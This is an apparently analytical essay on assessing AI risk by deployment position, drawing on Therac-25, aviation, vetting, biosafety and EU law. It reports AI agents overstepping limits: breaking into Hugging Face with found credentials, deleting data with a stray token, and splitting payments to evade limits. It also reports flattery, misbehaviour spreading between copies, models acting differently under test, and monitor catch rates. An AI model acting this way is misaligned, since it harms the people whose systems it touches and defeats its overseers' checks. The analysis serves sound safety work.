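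Redwood found no substantive analysis of loss of control in the system cards for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though OpenAI's card reported considerably more relevant evidence than the other two. Meta did better with Muse Spark by making an overall assessment, but it didn't mention spread. Only Anthropic's update on Mythos Preview discussed spread. Redwood largely agreed with that discussion but complained that Anthropic's overall assessments never referred to it.

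In the update, Anthropic answered that Mythos wasn't careful or strategic enough to plan its way around the monitoring. Redwood accepts this for Mythos but doubts that it will hold for long. A company might also reply that its earlier deployments showed no such spread, but this argument becomes weaker as models become more capable. The Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI agents urged one another on, has since weakened it further. Those agents had no evident long-term ambitions, though, so they are a better example of how misbehaviour can spread than of Redwood's worst case.

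Redwood proposes that Anthropic add a pathway for spread between copies and assess whether a model's motivations stay stable throughout a deployment. The August report has the same eight pathways as the February report, and none is specifically for spread.

### Which tools agents are getting

Risk reports cover a few models in a few organisations. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives a wider view of the affordances people are granting to agents. Stein collected 177,436 tools, created by developers between November 2024 and February 2026, from public servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to tools. Stein sorted the tools into those that read data, those that help with reasoning and those that act, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Stein then estimated use from download records, which were available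 for 42,498 of the tools.

Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27% of use to 65%. Most of this growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. These affordances are the hardest to assess because nobody can list every action a mouse click might perform. Software work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. The share of new servers that developers built with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, so agents increasingly help create one another's affordances.

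Stein rated each tool's stakes by matching it to an occupation and using an American scale of how much that occupation's decisions matter. Most action tools were medium-stakes, though tools for financial transactions were growing fast. This is a reasonable way to sort 177,000 tools, but it shares some of the weakness of ranking by subject, because a file editor gets the same score whether it changes a school newsletter or a water utility's list of valves.

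Stein recognises that an agent's tendency to misbehave comes from the underlying model, but the study measures only the tools. It can't show whether anyone called a tool after downloading it, and it leaves out the private tools that a bank or a ministry would build for itself, where h may be highest. It looks more useful as an early warning. For example, an unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own.

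### What an assessor still cannot observe

A download record doesn't show what permissions a tool has. Two companies may install the same database tool, one with a password that allows only reading and the other with a password that allows deletion. The second company may not know that its password allows deletion, just as Crane didn't know what his token could do.

Developers can be wrong about affordances even in their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access by mistake. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious. When Anthropic rated the risk from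 Mythos Preview as very low in April, it did not know about the January break-in.

The catch rate is also hard to observe, because nobody can count the failures that everybody missed. An assessor can estimate it by planting known bad actions in the records and counting how many the monitors find. If they find 45 out of 50, c is about 0.9 for actions like the planted ones, but it may be much lower for a kind of tampering the assessor didn't think of.

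Outside reviewers often see less than the developer does. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but they say that the company redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change during its review. They expect the terms of future reviews to be different. A reviewer with only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but not whether a network the developer believes is closed is actually open.

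## Rules that set requirements by position: software, personnel, biosafety and European AI law

Engineers, personnel offices and laboratory inspectors set requirements by position long before anyone deployed a language model. Software gives the clearest comparison because a faulty routine copied from one machine to another contains exactly the same fault in both, whereas a model's expression rate can change when it gets new tools. In the 1980s, two radiation machines shared such a fault, which blew fuses on one and killed patients on the other.

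### One fault in two radiation machines

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 were accelerators that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces how they came to share software. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French company, CGR, built the Therac-20 around an older machine that hospitals had already used without a computer. They kept the older machine's protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which prevent the beam from turning on when something is wrong. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start. It left out some of the protective hardware, relied on software for much of the protection, and reused routines from the Therac-20.

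In March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the treatment. Her machine, a Therac-25, needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a bug made the software miss most changes made during that time. Her quick correction left the machine set partly for X-rays and partly for electrons. The screen showed a tiny dose and the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. She was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to continue.

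The patient was prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggest that he received between 16,500 and 25,000, and he died five months after the overdose. In April the same operator made the same correction while treating another patient, who died within three weeks. These were two of six known Therac-25 overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The University of Chicago used a Therac-20 to teach students. Its fuses and circuit breakers had been tripping since the machine arrived, sometimes three times a week when a new class started, and then not at all for months. After hearing about Tyler, the physicist Frank Borger traced the problem to the same bug. New students often triggered it by editing their entries in unusual ways, but the protective circuits kept the beam off. Leveson and Turner call the error "just a nuisance" on this machine.

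The fault probably occurred more often in Chicago than in Tyler, where the centre had treated more than 500 patients before the first serious accident. An engineer who ranked the two machines by how often the bug appeared would have worried more about the safer one. In the expected-harm formula, the Therac-20 had a high p during term time, but its catch rate, c, was close to 1.

Catching the errors also hid the fault that caused them. Fuses blew for years, but nobody traced the problem to the software. Leveson and Turner criticise the common assumption that reused software must be safe because people have already used it extensively. They write that "safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used", not of the software itself. A company whose controls block an agent's bad commands should therefore record what they block, and review that record before moving the agent somewhere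 without those controls.

AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety in 1983 but excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure. It also used a generic rate of one software failure per 10,000 hours. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* objects that this is like giving every failure in a car the same probability, whether it affects the radio or the brakes. A single misbehaviour rate for a language model has the same weakness.

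As a first remedy, AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found the letter inadequate because it described neither the defect nor the danger. AECL then proposed correcting the software and adding a circuit that would shut off the beam independently of it.

Before AECL had installed these changes, a Therac-25 in Yakima, Washington, gave a patient perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The cause was a different bug, so the taped-down key didn't prevent it. An AECL manager said that the planned changes would have prevented the accident. Correcting one bug leaves the others in place, but an independent barrier can stop a fault that nobody has found yet. Leveson and Turner blame both poor software engineering and the decision to rely on software for safe operation.

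### Aviation software levels

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from what a failure would do to the aircraft and the people on it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives approximate limits on how often each kind of failure may happen:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience for passengers | No limit |
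| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Starting from minor failures, the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold with each step up in severity. If each step also did a hundred times as much harm, the limit on expected harm would be the same for every class. Catastrophic failures must also be impossible to cause through any single failure, however unlikely. PocketOS's storage would have failed a test of this kind, because one command erased both the data and the backups that customers could reach.

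Testing alone can't establish a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours. The rule used earlier for clean test runs would require about three billion flight hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flying. The FAA accepts that exhaustive tests of complex systems may be impossible, so it relies on development assurance, which means disciplined checks on how engineers specify, write and verify a system. These checks become more rigorous as the possible effects of a failure become more severe.

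For software, the main standard is DO-178C. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) explains that the standard assigns software a level from A, if its failure could be catastrophic, to E, if its failure would not affect safety. Wind River's *What Is DO-178C?* counts 71 objectives at level A and 62 at level C. The levels differ more in how many objectives someone other than the author must verify, with 30 at level A and 5 at level C.

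The level depends on what the software does in a particular aircraft. Suppose a program draws a map on passengers' screens. The FAA treats passenger entertainment as having no safety effect, as long as it can't, for example, start a fire or interfere with other equipment. If the manufacturer wants pilots to navigate by the same map, the program needs a higher level even though its code hasn't changed. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), a developer reusing software this way reviews its history for safety problems and, if its old level is too low for the new installation, upgrades the evidence and processes behind the software.

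A rule like this would have prompted new scrutiny of the Therac-20 routines when AECL reused them in the Therac-25, which had fewer interlocks. The FDA required AECL only to show that the Therac-25 was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market.

Developers of language models can't copy aviation's whole system. Aviation engineers write requirements and check the code against them, but nobody writes a neural network's weights line by line, so upgrading a model from level C to level A for one customer may have no clear meaning. The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic is easier to apply to language models, because a deployer can add a second barrier without understanding the weights.

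The FAA doesn't currently consider it feasible to quantify the chance that a pilot or mechanic will make a mistake. When a design depends on the crew to catch a failure, the manufacturer has to verify that the warning appears and that the crew will recognise it and can act in time. The water utility could do the same for the engineer who approves its agent's jobs, and might well find that the engineer can't act in time.

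### Vetting people for posts

Unlike software faults, people have dispositions, so personnel offices have to consider both what a post allows its holder to do and how the candidate is likely to behave. The US government rates the post first. Under the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, agencies must evaluate the duties of every covered position for their possible impact on national security, of which access to classified information is only one part.

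The Office of Personnel Management and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued the current rule on national security positions in 2015. An agency may give a position this designation only if the holder's "neglect, action or inaction" could have a material adverse effect on national security. The test covers negligence as well as betrayal, and an agency can apply it before the position has any candidates.

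Posts are rated at several levels, from low-risk to "special-sensitive". According to the Department of Commerce's *Position Sensitivity*, the hiring manager rates the post with a standard online tool and the human resources office validates the result. This rating determines the type and depth of the investigation, according to *Position Designation System (PDS) and Position Designation Tool (PDT)*, a page from DCSA, the US defence agency that handles vetting. The manager therefore applies their knowledge of the job to a scale they did not set.

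Some posts are high-risk without giving access to secrets. OPM's *Position Designation System* (2017) rates a post's "public trust" duties as well as its security sensitivity. A post in either of the two highest security categories automatically counts as high-risk for public trust, but the trade blog *Public Trust Positions* points out that a high-risk post need not be in either category. For example, an official who approves large payments might never see a classified document. A model that briefs a minister can likewise be high-risk without access to secrets.

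Deeper vetting costs more, so an agency has a reason not to apply it to everyone. *Public Trust Positions* lists $197 for a low-risk investigation and $455 for a moderate-risk one. Suppose the extra $258 reduces the chance of hiring someone who will do serious harm by one in 10,000. In a post where that person could do $100,000 of damage, the deeper investigation prevents $10 of damage on average, which is less than it adds to the bill. In a post where they could do $100 million of damage, it prevents $10,000 on average.

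In *Designation of National Security Positions in the Competitive Service, and Related Matters*, the government argues that proper investigations are essential because rating positions too low is dangerous, but concedes that it has to balance risk against cost. OPM and ODNI (2015) counted 29 written comments on the proposed rule, of which 24 opposed it and three supported it.

The personnel system is the closest precedent for assessing disposition and position together, because it uses the rating of the post to decide how much evidence to collect about the person. Apollo Research's framework stops after rating the position, and a developer's general alignment score describes only the model.

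A deployer could do the same with test runs. If L is the most expected harm it will accept in a given period, the highest tolerable expression rate is L / (N(1 − c)h). Because it takes about 3/p clean runs to show that a rate is below p, the number required is roughly

n = 3N(1 − c)h / L

With L set at $50,000, the invented positions from the first section give these results:

| Position | N(1 − c)h | Clean runs required |
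|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | $10,000 | None |
| Laboratory protocol | $50 million | 3,000 |
| Agent with production credentials | $500 million | 30,000 |
| The same agent after the company adds proper backups | $10 million | 600 |

The chatbot needs no test for guessing because its expected harm would stay below the limit even if it guessed every time. The backups reduce the vetting the agent needs by a factor of fifty, so a company may prefer to fix its storage first. These figures assume that the runs resemble the real work. Using a single L for every position also does not account for how much worse some kinds of harm are, which is one reason the government uses categories instead of dollars.

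The analogy between vetting officials and vetting models has limits. An official usually holds one post, while a model can fill thousands at once, so a vetting mistake affects all of them. But because copies of a model share the same training, a developer can investigate them once and reuse the results for similar positions. An official's record may cover decades of ordinary life, whereas much of a model's record comes from tests that it may have recognised as tests. Both kinds of record become unreliable if the new post differs too much from the old ones.

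### From biosafety levels to case-by-case assessment

For decades, biosafety had something close to a domain ranking. Earlier editions of the World Health Organization (WHO) laboratory biosafety manual, first published in 1983, sorted microbes into risk groups and laboratories into biosafety levels. Many people came to treat the two as a single scale, assuming that a microbe in risk group 3 required a laboratory at biosafety level 3.

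WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* replaced this with an assessment of each case. WHO considers the old classification a logical starting point, but says it encouraged the misconception that a microbe's risk group directly corresponds to a laboratory's biosafety level. The actual risk also depends on the procedure and the competence of the people doing it. The Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021) reports that the new edition was published on 21 December 2020 and discards both risk groups and biosafety levels.

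Suppose experienced staff at one laboratory test chemically inactivated samples of a dangerous bacterium, with a one-in-a-million chance of infection per session. At another, new students spin large volumes of a milder bacterium in a centrifuge, and their chance of infection is one in a thousand. Even if an infection with the dangerous bacterium is 50 times worse, each student session carries 20 times the expected harm. A rule based only on the microbe would put the stricter controls on the first laboratory, where the expected harm is lower.

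Cost was another reason for the change. While WHO was revising the manual, *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety* argued for more flexible laboratory design and for measures that were proportionate, affordable to maintain and suited to local conditions. A hospital that runs one low-risk test on a dangerous microbe could then spend its money on training instead of an elaborate ventilation system.

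The older levels are still recognisable in the new edition. The *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, from ABSA, an association of biosafety professionals, matches topics from levels 2 and 3 to "heightened control measures" and those from level 4 to "maximum containment measures". WHO has therefore kept graded sets of precautions, but a laboratory now chooses among them after assessing the work. The microbe is still part of that assessment but no longer determines the precautions by itself.

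The practical difficulty is making the assessment well. An inspector can check whether a laboratory has the equipment for its level. It is harder to check a judgement that a procedure is unlikely to spray droplets or that the staff are competent, especially if the laboratory made the judgement itself and a stricter answer would have cost it money. Two laboratories doing the same work could reach different conclusions, and an outsider may not know whether one has better information or is just more optimistic.

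This kind of assessment also requires institutions that some countries lack. The Microbiologist reports that later WHO guidance on high-consequence pathogens recommends an institutional biosafety committee with national oversight, and is meant especially to help countries without regulations. A company that assesses its own AI agents faces the same temptation to be lenient. A laboratory that lets a model run its robots would need people who understand the model as well as the microbes.

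### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI by use and by model. It lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and grading exams. It separately regulates general-purpose models, with extra duties for developers of the most capable models if these pose "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the EU as a whole.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until December 2027, therefore, a company that screens applicants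 with a general-purpose model does not have the high-risk duties, although the model's developer already has duties under the Act.

Developers can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with their duties, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Its Safety and Security chapter, from working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, applies only to models with systemic risk. According to a summary by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, developers of these models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation.

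That list looks partly like a ranking of domains, but the developer must then examine where each risk comes from. The Code treats capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk. The law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives the ability to evade human oversight as an example of a capability. Its examples of propensities include misalignment with human intent, unreliable performance and "lawlessness", and CSET adds the tendency to hallucinate. The habit of guessing instead of checking would also fit among the propensities.

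The Code also takes some account of deployment. Developers assessing a model should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system around it, the software others may build it into and the computing power available when it runs. They must also set trigger points for additional, lighter evaluations. A trigger can be the amount of computing power used in training, a change in the model's affordances or a change in who has access to it. This is close to the audit rule that Sharkey and colleagues proposed, though developers choose their own trigger points and must justify them.

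After release, developers must keep monitoring their models and report serious incidents. BCLP gives reporting deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers can learn from such reports about deployment positions they didn't foresee, but only after something has gone wrong there.

### When a general model enters a listed use

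Suppose a recruitment agency builds a system on a general model to rank job applicants. Once the high-risk duties apply, the agency counts as the provider of a high-risk system. It has to manage the risks, test the system and design it so that people can oversee it. It makes sense to give the agency these duties because it knows how recruiters use the ranking and whether a rejected applicant can be reconsidered.

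The agency knows much less about the model's disposition because it didn't train the model and can't inspect the training. The developer has to document the model's capabilities and limitations for companies that build on it, but it may never have measured how often the model favours the applicant a recruiter already seems to like. The developer's assessment under the Code concerned systemic risks, which don't include one agency's unfair shortlist. The agency therefore has to estimate p from its own tests, while the developer has most of the relevant evidence and no duty to assess this position. The Code encourages developers to cooperate with the companies that build on their models, which may help if the agency is a large customer.

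Many consequential positions aren't on the list, such as a coding agent at a company that makes booking software, where a bad command can disrupt every customer's business. The Act excludes AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover a system built only to brief a defence minister. The water utility's agent is a borderline case. The list includes safety components in the supply of water, but the utility could argue that an agent that books maintenance crews isn't one, even if a missed booking leaves a chlorine pump broken.

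A listed use can also cover very different positions. One agency might have two people review every rejection, while another sends rejections automatically. The Act partly accounts for this by exempting certain systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, as long as they don't profile people. A tool that only checks whether applications are complete might qualify. For systems that aren't exempt, the agency's own risk assessment has to account for differences in position.

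A related proposal would tie liability for harm caused by an agent to the agent's autonomy. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, sorts agents into five levels according to the scope of their work, who controls them and which tools they can use. Users would bear most of the liability at the lower levels, and developers would bear more as users lose control. The proposal follows British law on self-driving vehicles, which shifts liability away from the occupant once the car drives itself. This could give the recruitment agency's developer a stronger reason to share what it knows. But autonomy is a poor measure of the stakes. A model that only drafts briefings for a minister would rank near the bottom, while an agent that books holidays across the open web without supervision would rank near the top, even though the booking agent's worst mistake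 might only cost a family its deposit.

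## Whether an assessment by position can replace a ranking by domain

A ranking by autonomy puts the minister's adviser below the holiday-booking agent because autonomy is only one part of a model's position, and ranking by the subject of the task leaves out position entirely. The table instead compares six of the AI cases by position.

| Case | Disposition | Affordance | Who checked | What people could undo | Outcome |
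|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Guesses instead of checking | A token it found in a file | Nobody | The host could restore the data, but the customer could not | A weekend of disrupted rentals |
| Meta | Posts advice without approval | A discussion board | Nobody | Staff could close the access again | About two hours of exposed data |
| The simulated bank of Yu and colleagues | Splits a payment to evade a limit | A transfer tool | Software, in one version of the test | Everything | No real money moved |
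| Hugging Face | Ignores limits when permitted routes fail | Network access it took and credentials it found | Staff, who let the run continue | Very little | A break-in and copied code |
| ChatGPT update, 2025 | Flatters users | Text only | Testers, many of whom liked the model | The update, but not what users had done on its advice | Withdrawal within days |
| Ginkgo | Overrides a fixed requirement | Laboratory robots | Software, then instruments | The team could run the plate again | One wasted plate |

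None of these habits sounds catastrophic on its own. GPT-5 and OpenAI's agents both got around a requirement that blocked a goal, which led to a lost plate of reagents in one case and a break-in in the other. Six cases can't prove a rule, but in these the checks and the chance of undoing the damage explain the outcomes better than the habit does. Domain explains even less, since the PocketOS, Meta and Hugging Face cases would all count as software.

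Someone had given the AI systems access to the bank's transfer tool and Ginkgo's robots, but the agents at PocketOS and OpenAI found access themselves. The checks also differed in quality. Ginkgo's instruments were independent of the model, whereas ChatGPT's testers were among the people it flattered.

### The case for replacement

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument against rating a model apart from its use. They hold that, with a few exceptions, nobody can meaningfully ask whether an AI is safe without specifying a context. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a malicious page. The email may say only that a project deadline is near, and the model has no access to the linked page, so a developer could stop it from writing phishing emails only by stopping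 it from writing emails at all. They would put the main defences where the email arrives, such as scanners and lists of malicious addresses.

Their essay is mostly about misuse, and they think the argument applies "less strongly" to many other failures. One reason may be that a model asked to write an email can't check where the link leads, whereas PocketOS's agent could have read the documentation. When a model can get the missing context, a habit of looking for it makes the model safer in many positions. They also accept that studying models makes sense when people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice, which is close to the situation of a minister with a flattering adviser.

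For dispositions, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, offer a more direct argument. They write deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding around it (such as prompts, memory and tools) and C is the context, including the users and the oversight. They imagine two clinics that use identical weights. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. No test of the model alone can distinguish the two systems, although one of them guesses about the patient and the other doesn't.

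*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) supports the same conclusion for small firms. It found that the choice of model mattered far less than a configuration decision that a firm had probably never consciously made. Vendors specify tasks precisely in their evaluations, but a small firm may describe the job in a single sentence, so the vendor's result is of little use to it.

Firms doing the same work can also have very different catch rates. Terren notes in *Beyond Safe Models* (2025) that the EU's AI Act puts a multinational with its own lawyers in the same risk class as a small recruitment platform.

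### Flattery against disregard of limits

If the order of two dispositions changes between positions, no single ranking can be right for every position. The next table uses invented figures to compare flattery with disregard of limits. Each score is the expected harm per occasion in dollars, calculated by multiplying the expression rate by the average harm of a lapse. Lapses that somebody catches count as harmless.

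| Position | Flattery | Score | Disregard of limits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | 0.1 × $10 | 1 | 0.0001 × $10 | 0.001 |
| Infrastructure agent | 0.05 × $100 | 5 | 0.001 × $1 million | 1,000 |
| Ministerial adviser | 0.05 × $1 million | 50,000 | 0.0001 × $100,000 | 10 |

A companion chatbot has few limits that would matter much if it broke them. The infrastructure agent can praise an engineer's plan without changing the sensor readings, but it can open a valve it was told to leave alone. The ministerial adviser could do some harm by reading a file outside its brief, but much more by telling the minister that a neighbour's troops are bluffing.

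Flattery is worse than disregard of limits in the chatbot and the adviser, but the reverse is true in the infrastructure agent. A single ranking for all three would be wrong by a factor of 200 for the infrastructure agent if it put flattery first, and by a factor of 5,000 for the adviser if it put disregard of limits first.

The ranking can reverse even if expression rates stay the same across positions, though they often changed in the experiments with tools. In the infrastructure agent, an overstep does 10,000 times as much harm as a flattering answer, so overstepping scores higher there unless flattery is at least 10,000 times as common.

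A developer could try to keep a single list by averaging over its customers. Suppose that out of every million occasions, 999,000 are chatbot conversations, 990 are decisions by infrastructure agents and 10 are ministerial briefings. Flattery then causes about $1.5 million of expected harm and disregard of limits about $1 million. If the infrastructure agents' share doubles at the chatbots' expense, flattery stays at about $1.5 million and disregard of limits rises to about $2 million. The order changes because the mix of customers has changed, and the developer would need to know the deployment positions to notice.

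Some dispositions may be worse than others in every position, and those can be ranked without knowing the deployment. A tendency to hide faults is plausibly one of these, because it makes all of a model's other faults harder to catch. The example rules out a universal ranking, but it doesn't show that every comparison depends on position.

### What goes wrong with multiplication

The scores depend on multiplying a rate by a harm, and risk analysts have criticised a similar calculation for years. Several American methods for protecting infrastructure from terrorists used the formula

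risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the damage if it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula ignores correlations between its parts, that the risks it produces can't simply be summed, that its scores don't show a defender how best to spend money, and that its three inputs are subjective and ambiguous. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, stress that ignoring the correlations can reverse the formula's rankings, and that one toy example is enough to disprove a general claim that the formula sets priorities well.

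For example, two AI agents might each spend half their time on routine jobs, where a lapse costs $100, and half on critical jobs, where a lapse costs $10,000. Agent A lapses on 2% of routine jobs and no critical ones, while Agent B lapses on 1% of critical jobs and no routine ones.

| | Average lapse rate | Average cost of a lapse | Product of the averages | True expected harm per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
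| Agent A | 1% | $5,050 | $50.50 | $1 |
| Agent B | 0.5% | $5,050 | $25.25 | $50 |

The product makes A look twice as bad as B, but B actually does fifty times as much harm. The difference comes from the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

average of (p × h) = (average p × average h) + covariance of p and h

The covariance is −$49.50 for A, which is careful when it matters, and +$24.75 for B.

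Several factors can also worsen at once. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", or how much it can reach. They simulated customer-service agents that face an attack in 3% of sessions, where an attack makes harmful actions more likely, recovery less likely and the blast radius larger. Multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the simulated loss was $1,775. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee chose the numbers for illustration and built the connection between the factors into the simulation, so it shows how large the error from multiplying averages could be, not how large it is for real agents.

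Within a single position, N × p × (1 − c) × h gives the exact total harm as long as the assessor measures every factor on the same occasions. The result is wrong when the assessor takes p from a chat benchmark, c from the company's average for all reviews and h from the subject of the task.

Even correct figures may not predict what happens after a change. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepts that analysts can in principle multiply estimates that allow for dependence between the factors, but warns that feedbacks, in which a choice about one factor alters the others, "cannot be represented so simply". AI deployments have such feedbacks. Claude once left the question of permission to the access controls and requested production secrets, and people check less when a system is usually right. A deployer that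 adds a reviewer can't assume that only c has changed, so it has to measure p again.

### Capability and access rise together

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason to expect the factors to grow together as AI systems become more capable. In *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, he argues that more capable systems are more likely to be seriously misaligned without anyone detecting it. He also argues that companies will use them more and give them greater affordances because this is productive, and that the systems will be better at sabotage, escape and gaining power. Roughly, these mechanisms raise p, N and h, and greater skill at avoiding detection lowers c.

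Greenblatt guesses at the size of the effect for a company that makes no special effort to handle hidden misalignment. He expresses each level of risk as the chance of AI takeover that would be equally bad. His guesses are 0.25% for systems that speed up AI research threefold, about 5% for a tenfold speed-up, and 25% for systems just capable enough to automate the research fully. He calls the numbers "very uncertain" and sensitive to the details of the systems, so they are best read as one informed person's sense of how steeply the risk climbs.

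Going from 0.25% to 5% is a twentyfold increase. If three factors contributed equally, each would need to grow only by a factor of about 2.7. An assessor who looked at one factor and held the others fixed would see a modest change.

The same thing can happen on a small scale in an ordinary company. Suppose a new model guesses half as often as the old one, and the company responds by giving it access to systems where an error does ten times as much harm. Expected harm rises fivefold, even though the model has improved.

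Greenblatt also expects models in which serious misalignment is plausible to appear well before the overall risk becomes high, unless their reasoning stays readable. During that period, limited access would keep the stakes low. This supports assessing models by position, but a reassuring assessment could become outdated as soon as the company found the model more useful and gave it more access.

### Arguments for keeping a ranking

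A task's domain is still somewhat informative. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) found that in scenarios involving wrongdoing, models with tools contacted outsiders in up to 43.4% of cases, and that their behaviour varied by domain. It suggests that risk assessments take the domain into account. Assessors can do this without ranking by domain, just as the WHO's biosafety manual still considers the microbe but no longer bases precautions on it alone. Domain also remains useful for classifying misuse.

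Timing is a harder problem, because a developer needs to know which flaws to work on when it chooses training data and rewards, months before most customers have decided what to do with the model. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, complains that many policy proposals fail to confront the realities of safely *creating* powerful AI. An assessment that began only when a customer signed a contract would have this weakness. But training and testing are positions too, with their own networks, credentials and overseers, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from one of them. A developer can assess those positions immediately, but for later ones it has to guess who its customers will be. Ranking by domain also requires a guess about who will use the model's answers.

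A general-purpose model may also fill thousands of positions, far more than its developer could examine. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute calls many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling and recommends that deployers assess the risks of their own uses rather than systemic risks. This is a sensible division of work, but it leaves out harms that no single deployer can see.

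A deployer could assess its own position perfectly and still not know that other deployments would fail at the same time. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, a single agent needs a reserve of $2,245 against its rare but recoverable losses. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needs only $153, because they seldom fail together. If all 256 share one underlying model, each needs $782, about five times as much. The extra risk comes from the shared model, so a developer or regulator has to estimate it across deployments.

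Affordances also change without notice, as when a hosting company adds a command to its API, a colleague leaves a password in a file, or an administrator widens a role for a quick repair. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, deployers may also face pressure to spend less on safeguards such as limited permissions when these are costly or slow to develop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do, so risk assessors often refuse to approve one and many agents never get past the experimental phase. An assessment by position is therefore hard to do and quickly goes out of date, while a rating by subject is unaffected by such changes only because it leaves affordances out.

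### Dispositions that change their own position

The most serious objection is that models seeking more access or hiding their faults can leave the position an assessor described, as test agents did in 2026.

A small chance that an agent will reach a more dangerous position than the one assessed can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose an agent's disregard of limits scores 0.001 in a sealed test environment and 1,000 on live infrastructure, and the agent has a one-in-10,000 chance per occasion of reaching that infrastructure. The expected harm is then about 0.1, a hundred times the assessor's score for the test environment.

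Risk analysts have met a similar difficulty with human opponents. The Department of Homeland Security models earthquakes, floods and hurricanes by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, and the National Research Council judged those models to be near the state of the art. The same multiplication failed for terrorism, where attackers, unlike natural hazards, may well study what the defender expects.

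In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work, and chooses the middle one. Any ranking the experts produce will therefore be wrong. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test could make an assessment wrong in a similar way.

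Brown and Cox also show how the best defence changes when an attacker can gather information first. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success, attack B has a 60% chance, and an undefended success kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 for one of the attacks or to 200,000 for each. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't, defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. Splitting the defence also suits an agent that tries one route after another. Blocking only its most likely way out helps less than it seems to, because the agent will move on to the next.

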